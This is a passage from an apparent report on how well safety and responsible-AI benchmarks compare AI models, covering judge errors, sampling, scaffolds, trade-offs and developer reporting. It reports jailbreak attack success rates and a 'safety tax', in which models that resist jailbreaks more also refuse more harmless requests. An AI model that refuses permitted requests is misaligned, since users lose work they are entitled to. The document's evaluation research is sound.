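The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. COMPL-AI's calibration tests use a measure closely related to the second, so their results should depend less on accuracy. However, COMPL-AI also scores transparency using general-ability tests, which measure how capable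 a model is.

A high correlation with general ability doesn't prove that a test is invalid. More capable models may be less likely to repeat falsehoods, or the companies that build them may also do more safety training. Safety training can't fully explain the correlation for TruthfulQA, which was still 69.7% among base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. If a property improves with ability anyway, a higher score can reflect a real improvement, but the developer doesn't deserve credit for a separate safety effort. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is valid either, because random scores would also correlate weakly with ability.

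Later results suggest that a model's refusal rate doesn't simply rise or fall with its ability. In the AIR-Bench results that Yu and colleagues used, Llama 3 8B refused 80% of requests for sexual content, while the much more capable 70B model refused 53%. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version with newer models, gives Llama 3 8B a score of 0.85 for requests to depict violence and Grok 4.3 only 0.40. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, so highly capable models can also score well. This fits the 2024 finding that resistance to jailbreaks correlated only weakly with ability.

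The estimate of "around half" does not cover explainability or privacy, two of the main subjects of this report, because Ren and colleagues included no benchmarks for them. They also left out transparency, saying it had no well-established benchmark.

### What an imperfect test can still show

Wallach and colleagues say they have heard the objection that current evaluations may be flawed but "kind of work". They reply that this is no longer good enough when companies deploy AI so widely. But the objection is partly right, because a test that doesn't support a broad claim can still support a narrow one.

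Bean and colleagues illustrate this with GSM8K. They judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics, although some of its questions have probably leaked into training data. The problem arises when someone treats the same score as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Similarly, the invented company's 96% is good evidence that its chatbot, with its current instructions, refused about 480 of these 500 requests. That is useful to know, and the company could publish it in those words instead of calling it a safety score.

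Failures are often more informative than passes. If a chatbot gives working instructions for a poison in one of 500 responses, it can produce them, however incomplete the test is. But if a model passes all n items drawn at random from a population of requests, its failure rate in that population could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the 95% confidence level. For 500 items, that is 0.6%, or up to 6,000 harmful answers per million requests. Even this limit assumes that later requests resemble the test items, and attackers will look for requests that don't.

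Someone still needs to read the response behind a reported failure, because the judge may have labelled a harmless paraphrase of a song as a copyright violation. Failing on an obviously dangerous request, like those in SimpleSafetyTests, is stronger evidence of a problem than failing on a borderline one.

Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do with bridges. This can't be right for how often harm occurs. In their own calculation, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 19.4% of the test requests for sexual content, but the estimated frequency in real use was only about 1.2%, because most people never ask for it. The idea works better for the range of possible failures, because a model has at least the weaknesses that a test has confirmed and probably others that nobody has tested for.

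## Whether a higher score means a safer system

Suppose a hospital chooses assistant A over assistant B because A has the higher safety score. Even if the test measures what its name suggests, the step from "A scores higher" to "A is safer" depends on five premises:

1. Both models took the same test in the same way.
2. The result carries over to other tests of the same property.
3. It carries over to the system the hospital will use, with its own instructions, filters and tools.
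4. A's lead on this property doesn't come with a loss on another.
5. One scale can weigh all the properties against each other.

A narrower conclusion needs fewer premises. "A refused more of these requests" needs only the first, while "A is safer overall" needs all five.

### The same test in the same way

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attacker gets a harmful answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing two such rates makes sense only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate estimates its quantity accurately. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

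Published comparisons sometimes measure the things they compare in different ways. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. But the researchers judged the new attack by the best of 392 responses to each request and the older one by a single response. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

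The number of attempts matters just as much when testers compare models. Earlier researchers had reported that Llama 2 7B gave a harmful answer to 31% of 160 plain requests when they sampled one response to each. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each request, counted the request if any response was harmful, and got 83%. They also used a different judge and made the model's choice of words more random, so repetition may not explain the whole difference. A reader who saw these two scores reported for different models would probably not realize that differences in testing alone could produce the gap.

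Systems tested under different conditions can also receive the same grade. On MLCommons' AILuminate test, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tested with external filters, and Phi 4, tested without them, were both graded "very good". Stanford HAI warns that the filtered and unfiltered groups are not directly comparable.

Even the same prompts, number of attempts and judge may not be enough, because a judge can make different mistakes on different models. The reported rate depends on how many harmful answers the judge catches and how many harmless ones it wrongly flags:

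reported rate = (catch rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems. The catch and false-alarm rates below follow from their other figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful answers | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Catch rate | 76% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 30% |
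| Reported rate | 46% | 60% |

B looks 14 percentage points worse only because the judge is quicker to call its answers harmful. Something similar has happened with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

Simple scoring programs can have the same problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used a program to find each model's choice in multiple-choice tests. Llama 4 often discussed several options before settling on one, and the program sometimes recorded an option from this discussion as the answer. Changing the program to take the last option mentioned raised Llama 4's score on the bias test BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0%. The change made no material difference to the other models' scores.

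Testers can correct for a judge's mistakes if people label a sample of each system's answers. The labels give the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate on each system. The formula then gives a true rate of (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16), or 50%, for A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), also 50%, for B. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system, which they say researchers rarely do. The correction depends on accurate labels, however, and people often disagree about what counts as a privacy leak.

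Differences between scores can also be due to chance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a general warning that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. If two models refuse 90% and 86% of 100 separate requests, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 13 points, so the second model could be the better one. With 2,500 requests, the interval shrinks to between about 2 and 6 points. But if the judge's mistakes created the 4-point gap, a larger test would only make the wrong result look more certain.

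### Carrying over to other tests

Generalisability theory, a method from educational testing, can show whether a ranking of models depends on the choice of test. It splits the variation in scores into differences between models, differences between tests, and the interaction between the two. An interaction means that some models do relatively better on one test and others on another.

Suppose three models take one test and then one of two alternatives:

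| Model | First test | Harder test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 65 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 75 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 85 |

Every model scores 5 points lower on the harder test than on the first, so the ranking stays the same. The reversed test has the same average score as the harder one but ranks the models in the opposite order, so their order depends entirely on which test is used. Each model averages 77.5 across the first and reversed tests, so that average can't rank them.

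The generalisability coefficient, G, summarises this. In the simplest case, where V stands for variance:

G = V(models) ÷ (V(models) + V(interaction) ÷ number of tests)

G is 1 for the first test combined with the harder one, and 0 for the first test combined with the reversed one. Adding tests raises G as long as the models really differ, because averaging partly cancels out the interactions.

Gringras applied this to six leading models from February 2026, using four software set-ups and 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. The benchmarks were BBQ, TruthfulQA, a test of sycophancy, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, which checks whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. After removing empty responses and records from the wrong model or prompt, Gringras analysed 60,112 responses.

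For the five models with complete results, G was 0.251, meaning that about a quarter of the variation in their average scores reflected differences that would probably persist with other benchmarks and set-ups. Gringras' figures imply that the models' underlying averages had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, while the choice of benchmarks and set-ups added an error of about 4.5 points. Tripling the benchmarks to 12 and doubling the set-ups to 8 would raise G only to about 0.51.

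These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for G runs from 0 (useless) to 0.879 (very good). The estimate was 0.00 before Gringras removed the faulty records, and 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a decision to deploy a model on a single combined score, but doesn't claim to have proved that such a score is worthless. That seems right. Five models are too few to settle the question, but anyone who wants to use a combined score should have evidence that it is reliable, and this study doesn't provide any.

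Gringras also split the variation in individual responses by source. The benchmark accounted for 15.1%, the model for 1.5%, and the interaction between the two for 1.9%. The benchmark's share mostly reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others, like the harder test in the table. The interaction is more worrying because it can change how models rank from one benchmark to another, and it accounted for more variation than the overall difference between models.

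This is only indirect evidence about the second premise, because the four benchmarks test different properties. A model can be both fair and sycophantic, so low generalisability across these benchmarks is a reason not to average their scores, but it doesn't show that two tests of sycophancy would disagree.

Another of Gringras' experiments comes closer to showing that. Five models answered the same 70 sycophancy questions in two formats, first choosing from a list and then writing a free answer. The table gives the share of responses in which the models didn't simply agree with the user.

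| Model | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 led by 15 points in one format and Claude Opus 4.6 led by 15 points in the other. Scores for bias and truthfulness were also higher with free answers, but only by about 5 or 6 points on average. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the free ones, so the experiment can't separate the effects of format and scorer. Either way, two published scores are hard to compare if they come from different formats and scorers.

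*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) found a similar gap in 13 older models. It turned 1,442 harmful requests into multiple-choice questions, each with one harmless answer and one harmful one. Most models did worse at picking or recognising the harmless answer than at writing one. GPT-4, for example, could respond safely to a plain request but choose the harmful answer when the same request was multiple-choice.

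Results may not carry over within a single property either. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models in *aiXamine*. In the jailbreak-resistance tests, the average gap between a model's best and worst categories was 47 points out of 100. They conclude that resisting one style of jailbreak is almost no guarantee of resisting another. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because some attacks may be harder for every model to resist. In that case the models' ranking could still carry over, as it does to the harder test in the invented example. Khan and Hadfield-Menell provide more direct evidence against the second premise. They found that models' privacy ranks on one benchmark poorly predicted their ranks on another.

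A defender of benchmarks could argue that a test only has to predict how the model will behave in use, not how it will do on every other test. This is a good reason to prefer free answers when testing a chatbot, since its users rarely give it a list of options. But the argument relies on the third premise instead of the second, because the test now has to resemble the system that people will use.

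### Carrying over to the deployed system

Companies often put a model inside a scaffold, which is software that decides what the model sees and what happens to its output. Gringras compared direct use of each model with three simple scaffolds:

- In a ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, such as a calculator.
- In a multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first one's answer, and the first may revise it.
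- In a map-reduce scaffold, the model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each separately and combines the answers.

The average share of safe responses was 75.9% with direct use, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic stayed within 2 percentage points of direct use, the margin Gringras had chosen in advance for practical equivalence. This is decent evidence that the average result from direct use can carry over when a scaffold leaves the question intact.

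The averages hide differences between models, however. The critic lowered GPT-5.2's score by 3.9 points and raised Llama 4's by 3.8. Map-reduce changed the ranking of the five models with results on all four benchmarks:

| Model | Direct use | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 66.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% |
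| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 67.9% |

Llama 4 rose from last place to second, and Claude's lead over it shrank from 18 points to about 2. On sycophancy alone, Claude's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2% while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

Much of the drop in safe answers under map-reduce may be an artefact of multiple-choice tests. When the model split a question into parts, the parts usually left out the answer options. Gringras repeated the test on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, including the options with every part. Claude answered 189 safely in direct use, 157 with ordinary map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce when the options were included. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4.

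So the 7-point average fall doesn't mean that map-reduce makes every product 7 points more dangerous, since people who use a hospital assistant, for example, don't usually ask it multiple-choice questions. But the same mechanism could matter there. If software split up a request for a patient's discharge letter and dropped the line that named the recipient, the model couldn't determine what that person was allowed to know.

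Differences between deployed systems can also come from the scoring. When Gringras tested some widely used agent frameworks, a scoring program that searched for a single capital letter counted the pronoun "I" as a chosen option. With this error, two frameworks differed by 48 points on a test of factual knowledge. Fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the error by reading the raw responses, after a statistical check of alternative analyses had failed to detect it.

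Gringras also used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, to build most of the evaluation software. Without that model's results, map-reduce still lowered the score by 5.6 points, so the main result doesn't depend on that model, though an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

A hospital can't expect a benchmark's creators to test its particular assistant, but it can use public scores to choose a few candidates and then test each one with its own instructions, filters and records. This takes much less work than testing every model on the market, and it gives the hospital a measurement to use in place of the third premise.

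### Paying for one gain with another loss

Deniz and colleagues grouped their 46 tests into nine areas and scored each from 0 to 100, with higher always better. These are the results for four models in three of the areas:

| Model | Resisting jailbreaks | Answering harmless requests | Privacy | Overall (nine areas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 69.4 | 81.8 |
| Claude 4.5 | 98.5 | 82.3 | 78.7 | 80.0 |
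| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 94.4 | 91.1 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 | 79.6 | 48.4 | 76.3 |

GPT-5 scored almost 4 points higher overall than its predecessor GPT-4o but nearly 22 points lower on privacy, so a buyer who looked only at the overall score would miss the drop in privacy.

The privacy score averages four tests, so it can't show what became worse. The tests cover memorised personal details, refusals of requests for private information, and judgements about when sharing is appropriate. None covers how an assistant handles records it can access.

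Across the 121 models, resistance to jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with willingness to answer harmless requests. Deniz and colleagues call this a "safety tax", meaning that stronger refusals make models less useful. The correlation is moderate, and differences in one score account for only about 15% of the differences in the other. Because it compares models from different developers, it can't show what would happen if one developer made a particular model harder to jailbreak.

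Privacy scores were nearly unrelated to most of the others, with an average correlation of 0.13, ignoring sign. The exception was a correlation of 0.38 with safety alignment, which here means avoiding harmful content. These results have mixed implications for the fourth premise. They suggest that a developer needn't give up privacy to improve in other areas, but also that good scores in those areas are weak evidence of good privacy.

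Experiments that change one thing about a model are better evidence of a trade-off. Deniz and colleagues compared versions of the same base model after different kinds of further training. Training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 lowered one base model's score for robustness to small changes in wording from 56.9 to 2.6. But another training method improved the same kind of score on a different base model, so the loss depends on the method.

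Stanford HAI's chapter on responsible AI cites three studies of trade-offs, but none of them experimented on a current chatbot.

In the first study, *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers to classify people's gender from photos, using four datasets. They changed the training to improve one property at a time and measured the effect on the others. Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's data affects the model, improved privacy but made the models less fair, less explainable and less accurate. According to HAI, accuracy fell by as much as 33 percentage points. Training meant to improve fairness did so only for the most biased models and reduced fairness in the others.

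The second study, by Cecchini and colleagues in 2024, compared 11 language models that are now old. GPT-4 had the highest scores for robustness (0.91 out of 1) and accuracy (0.67), while Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output (0.98). Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 for avoiding toxic output. The ranking therefore depends on the property measured, but the models also differed in many other ways, so these results don't show that improving robustness makes a model more toxic.

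The third, *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025), by Wasif and colleagues, concerns institutions that train a shared model without pooling their data. Its four datasets included brain scans and credit card fraud records. HAI reports that stronger differential privacy lowered accuracy at detecting Alzheimer's disease by 14.8 percentage points. The effect was worse at hospitals with less data, where missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%. A single accuracy figure for all the hospitals would not show this difference between them.

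HAI concludes that improving one dimension of responsible AI tends to worsen another. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews every pairing of fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty measurement, and describes how efforts to improve one can harm the other. The review supports HAI's conclusion but doesn't show how often these harms occur.

The studies also contain counterexamples. When Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained their classifiers on more varied images, robustness, explainability and accuracy all improved, with only minor losses in privacy and fairness. In the federated study, two privacy methods based on encryption kept fairness more stable than adding noise did, though they needed two to three times as much computing power. Further training of the medical model Med42, described in the section on privacy, reduced leaks and improved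 its answers. Trade-offs are common enough that a buyer should check for them, but a gain in one score isn't evidence of a loss in another. Checking requires measuring both on the same version of the model.

### Weighing the properties on one scale

Even with perfect measurements, someone has to decide how much each property matters. Suppose two models have these scores:

| | Transparency | Explainability | Privacy | Equal weights | Explainability counts double |
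|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 90 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 85 | 68.3 | 68.75 |

With equal weights, A averages 70 and B about 68.3. If explainability counts double, B averages about 68.8 and A 62.5. B overtakes A once explainability counts about 17% more than each of the other two properties, and few people could justify a weight that precisely.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because their effect depends on how widely each test spreads its scores. Suppose every model received 50 points for taking part in the explainability test, plus half its original score. A's 40 would become 70, and B's 70 would become 85. The models would not have changed, but A would now win by 77.5 to 76.25 even with explainability counting double, because halving the gap between their explainability scores cancels the doubled weight.

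Rankings based on real scores also change with the weights. Deniz and colleagues ranked their top 15 models under six sets of weights for different users, such as a healthcare provider, which would care more about privacy and factual errors, and a company that wants a coding assistant. The model in first place changed in four of the six. On average, 27% of pairs of models swapped order between one set of weights and another, and GPT-4o's best and worst rankings were 13 places apart.

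When Deniz and colleagues tried 10,000 random sets of weights for the combined score, models tended to stay in the same tier, although their order within a tier changed. A combined score can therefore help a buyer rule out a model near the bottom, but it's much less useful for choosing between two near the top.

A more fundamental objection is that a high score on one property can't always make up for a low score on another. A hospital that must protect patients' records can't accept more leaks just because the developer published its energy use. It could instead set a minimum score for each property. With a minimum of 45, A would fail on explainability and B would pass on all three, even though A has the higher equally weighted average. With a minimum of 60, both would fail.

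Setting minimums also requires judgement, because a score of 59.9 isn't meaningfully worse than 60. Defenders of weighted scores usually point out that buyers have to weigh the properties, at least implicitly, to choose a system. This is a reason to let each buyer choose the weights, which isn't possible when a publisher provides only the total.

### The comparisons that survive

A comparison is most trustworthy when both models took the same test under the same conditions, the gap is large, and the conclusion is limited to the property tested. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o on jailbreaks, 90.2 to 51.4, meets these criteria. Deniz and colleagues ran the same three tests on both models and left the providers' filters on. A gap of 39 points is hard to explain by chance or a biased judge, so it is good evidence that GPT-5 resists these kinds of attack better. It doesn't show that GPT-5 is safer overall,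 partly because GPT-4o leads by 22 points on privacy.

GPT-5's overall lead over Gemini 3, 81.8 to 80.6, is weak evidence that it is safer. The gap is small and the total depends on the weights, so a buyer who chose different weights could reasonably rank Gemini 3 first.

No fixed gap in points is large enough to show that the higher-scoring system is safer. On 100 requests, chance alone can produce a difference of 9 points, and the biased judge in Chouldechova and colleagues' example produced a difference of 14 points. Changing the format of the sycophancy test changed the gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 by 30 points, so even a gap of that size may not hold in another format.

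A buyer can sometimes compare models on several properties without choosing exact weights. Claude 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B are within a point of each other on jailbreaks, but Claude scores about 3 points higher on answering harmless requests and 30 points higher on privacy. Almost any weighting of those three properties would put Claude first. Adding fairness would make the choice less clear, because Qwen scores 8.5 points higher there.

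## What developers report, and proposals for common tests

The jailbreak results for GPT-5 and GPT-4o can be compared because one research team ran the same tests on both models. Developers could save outsiders much of this work by publishing results from the same tests. They often publish such results for general ability but rarely for responsible AI.

### The reporting record since 2025

For the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI checked which results developers had published for seven leading models. It looked for results on nine capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and nine responsible-AI benchmarks.

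| Model | Capability tests reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI tests reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results and 5 of the 63 possible responsible-AI results. GPT-5.2's only responsible-AI result was for StrongREJECT, which no other developer reported. The other four are for Claude and Mistral, which share at most one test. So with these results, at most two of the seven models can be compared on any of the nine responsible-AI tests.

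Developers had reported 9 of the 25 responsible-AI results in the 2024 table, a much larger share. Stanford used different tests and models that year, so the difference isn't good evidence that reporting became worse.

Even a full table would have been little help to a hospital comparing models on privacy, because none of the nine tests was designed to measure transparency, explainability or privacy. They cover subjects such as bias, factual accuracy, hacking and manipulation. A developer could also publish a long account of its own privacy tests and still have an empty column, because the table includes only results from the nine tests.

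*Who Evaluates AI’s Social Impacts?*, a 2025 study whose lead authors include Reuel, looked for any reporting on seven subjects, including privacy, bias, sensitive content and environmental costs. The researchers collected 186 reports that developers had published with new models, and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. They graded the detail on each subject from 0 to 3:

- 0: no evaluation
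- 1: a vague mention
- 2: a concrete result with little explanation of the method
- 3: enough detail to understand the result in context

Calculated from the study's quarterly figures, the average for privacy across the 186 release reports is about 0.28, compared with 0.91 for sensitive content such as hate speech. None of the reports for the 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025 mentioned a privacy evaluation. The 11 models in the next quarter averaged 0.64 for privacy.

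| Developer | Privacy | Sensitive content | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.27 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 0.50 | 1.75 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | 0.47 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 0.11 | 1.33 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

These grades measure detail, not quality, so a developer could earn a 3 by describing a bad test thoroughly.

The study's main comparison, an average score of 0.77 for developers' reports and 2.64 for third-party evaluations, probably overstates the difference. Developers received a zero for each subject they ignored. Third-party papers often cover only one or two subjects, and their average couldn't be as high as 2.64 if the subjects they left out counted as zeros. The figures still show that third parties usually describe their tests thoroughly, while developers often report nothing.

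Reporting on environmental impact declined most clearly, from an average of 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025. The 2022 figure covers only four models, but the researchers also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail up to Llama 2 but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent model in the study.

### More testing without comparable results

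Stanford's table covers models released in 2025, so it can't show whether developers have reported more of these tests since. Some later documents report a lot of safety testing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for Anthropic's November 2026 models. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. This one covers biological threats, cybersecurity, harmlessness, the safety of AI agents, and honesty, with separate sections on work by METR, a non-profit evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

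Long documents can still leave out information readers need to interpret the results. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision not to move the model into its next category of biological risk, but wants to know what score would have changed that decision.

Developers often compare a new model only with their own earlier ones. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model performed similarly to its predecessors on prompts about usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. Anthropic had also updated its tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new kinds of misuse, which makes the tests more relevant but the new results harder to compare with old ones.

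Test conditions can also differ within a single document. In its August update for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because these account for most use. It runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to find the limit of what the models can do. Both choices are sensible, but the safety results may not apply at maximum effort. If another company ran its safety tests at high effort, differences between the two sets of results could come from the settings as well as the models.

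Even a model's name may not identify what a developer tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable for cybersecurity and biology. Their refusal rates could therefore differ because of the safeguards alone.

### Why developers don't publish comparable results

One well-supported explanation is that developers test their models internally but don't publish results from shared tests. Stanford HAI notes that leading companies evaluate their models internally and hire or assign people to attack them, but rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare. The system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI fit this description.

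This doesn't explain why a company wouldn't also publish a StrongREJECT score. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran that test on 13 models, so a company that can train a leading model can afford to run it. The company may consider its own tests harder or more relevant, or see little value in reporting another score near 100%. It may also worry about competitors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that publishing internal measurements gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. That concern is more plausible for capability scores than for a refusal rate.

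A second explanation is that some properties depend too much on context for a universal score. Stanford HAI gives the example of a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool but not a clinical diagnosis. Some privacy questions, such as who should receive a patient's records, also depend on context. But whether a model recites phone numbers from its training data depends much less on who uses it. HAI considers resistance to jailbreaks more uniform across uses, yet only one of the seven developers reported StrongREJECT. Context therefore explains only some of the missing results.

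The third explanation is that developers select favourable results. The best evidence comes from the ten interviews with developers in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* One interviewee said that companies avoid reporting environmental effects because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

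Developers reported environmental costs more often in the past, which suggests that incentives changed rather than that measurement became impossible. For privacy, the researchers also blame a lack of reliable methods, and some interviewees mentioned a shortage of staff. The interviews support selective reporting as one cause, but they don't show that a company ran one of Stanford's nine tests and hid a bad result.

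Preregistration would provide better evidence. A developer would publish a list of planned tests before running them, then report every result. A missing result would still need an explanation, but readers would know that the developer had planned the test.

### Standardising the description of a benchmark

In 2024, Sokol and colleagues proposed BenchmarkCards, a template for standardising how creators describe their benchmarks. Each card records details such as a benchmark's purpose, method, data sources and limitations. Creators could still use their own prompts and scoring rules.

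A card could have prevented some of the confusion about COMPL-AI's privacy test by stating that the models might never have trained on the test's email addresses, alongside the benchmark's purpose. Cards would also help a buyer tell a test of memorised data from a test of whether an assistant sends records to the wrong person.

But describing two different tests in the same format doesn't make their scores comparable. A benchmark card also can't record every later run, in which a tester might change the judge, add filters or allow 392 attempts instead of one.

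According to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, earlier templates such as model cards and system cards have become fairly standard, but developers still include different evaluations in them. A template can make an omission easier to notice, but someone has to require developers to fill in the empty fields.

### Standardising how evaluators run tests

The international network whose advice on consistent scoring appeared in the first section published more detailed guidance for third-party evaluators in the same document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). Its main steps are:

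1. Decide what the evaluation is for, define the property to measure and list what the test leaves out.
2. Inspect the benchmark's items and scoring. Check whether models may have seen the items in training and whether the scores still separate leading models.
3. Adjust prompts and settings on one set of items, and report results from another.
4. Run each item several times, and compare a judge model's labels with people's on a representative sample.
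5. Record the model version, provider, settings and safeguards, and keep the full logs of both the model and the judge.
6. Read responses to look for errors, and report the uncertainty of the results.

The third step prevents evaluators from choosing settings that happen to work well on the final test. NAAIMES suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 500 items, an evaluator might use 5 for exploration, 370 for tuning and 125 for the final test.

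Testing on fewer requests makes the result less precise. If a model refuses 90% of 125 requests, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for 500 requests. NAAIMES acknowledges that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of items matters more. An evaluator who makes no adjustments could reasonably use all 500 for the final result.

The guidance would fix many of the problems described in this report, but it formally covers few of the tests. It excludes refusal testing, tests of agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which rules out most tests of privacy leaks. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results. Evaluators could still follow many of its steps, especially checking the judge and keeping logs.

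NAAIMES based much of its advice on NIST AI 800-2, guidance from the US standards agency. It took three principles from NIST: make results comparable, make the test resemble real use, and control costs. These can conflict. Identical prompts make results easier to compare, but prompts written for a hospital's own assistant may better predict how the assistant will perform there.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network plans further guidance, particularly on agents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has already published advice on testing whole systems in realistic settings. That advice is closer to what the hospital needs, because its assistant combines a model with instructions, filters and access to records.

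### What European rules require

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act (2024 text) requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models classified as posing systemic risk, which are the most powerful ones. Providers must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document adversarial testing.

Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply. OpenAI says it was the first US company to sign. As NAAIMES notes, an appendix to the code's Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

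Internal validity means that the result isn't an artefact of the test, such as a judge mistaking a warning for a refusal. External validity means that the result carries over to real conditions. Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the evaluation should get a consistent result.

These requirements standardise the evidence that an evaluation must provide, but they don't prescribe one benchmark for every developer. Two companies could comply using different tests and publish results that can't be compared. Standards bodies could narrow the choice of tests by agreeing on protocols for particular risks. That would help less with ordinary privacy and explainability, because the duty to evaluate systemic risks concerns large-scale harms and applies to only some models.

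### Letting auditors see private evidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) argues that publishing more information isn't enough, because companies have good reasons to keep some security details private and other details need expert interpretation. It proposes that independent auditors get secure access to this information, check companies' claims and publish conclusions that others can use.

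An auditor could, for example, examine all the safety tests a company ran instead of only those in its system card. This would address selective reporting more directly than a better template would. The proposal also lets auditors choose their own measures, so a company couldn't limit them to tests it does well on.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first, which they call the peak of current practice, relies more on information from the company and mainly covers particular systems. They recommend it as a baseline for developers of leading models. The second requires more private information and a broader examination of the company, and they want the most advanced companies to reach it soon. The fourth would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company, but neither it nor the third is feasible yet.

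An audit report would state its level, scope, assumptions and conclusions in a standard structure. It would also expire when its assumptions no longer held. If a supplier replaced the model behind a hospital's assistant, the hospital couldn't keep relying on an audit of the old model.

Auditing has its own conflict of interest, because an auditor who wants more work has a reason to please the company that pays. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships, restricting moves between companies and auditors, and exploring other ways to pay auditors. Their plan focuses on misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harmful social effects. That includes theft of user data, but testing whether explanations are faithful would need a separate justification. Auditors also need valid tests, and private access to a model doesn't give them an agreed way to measure its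 true reasons.

### Proposals for common measurements

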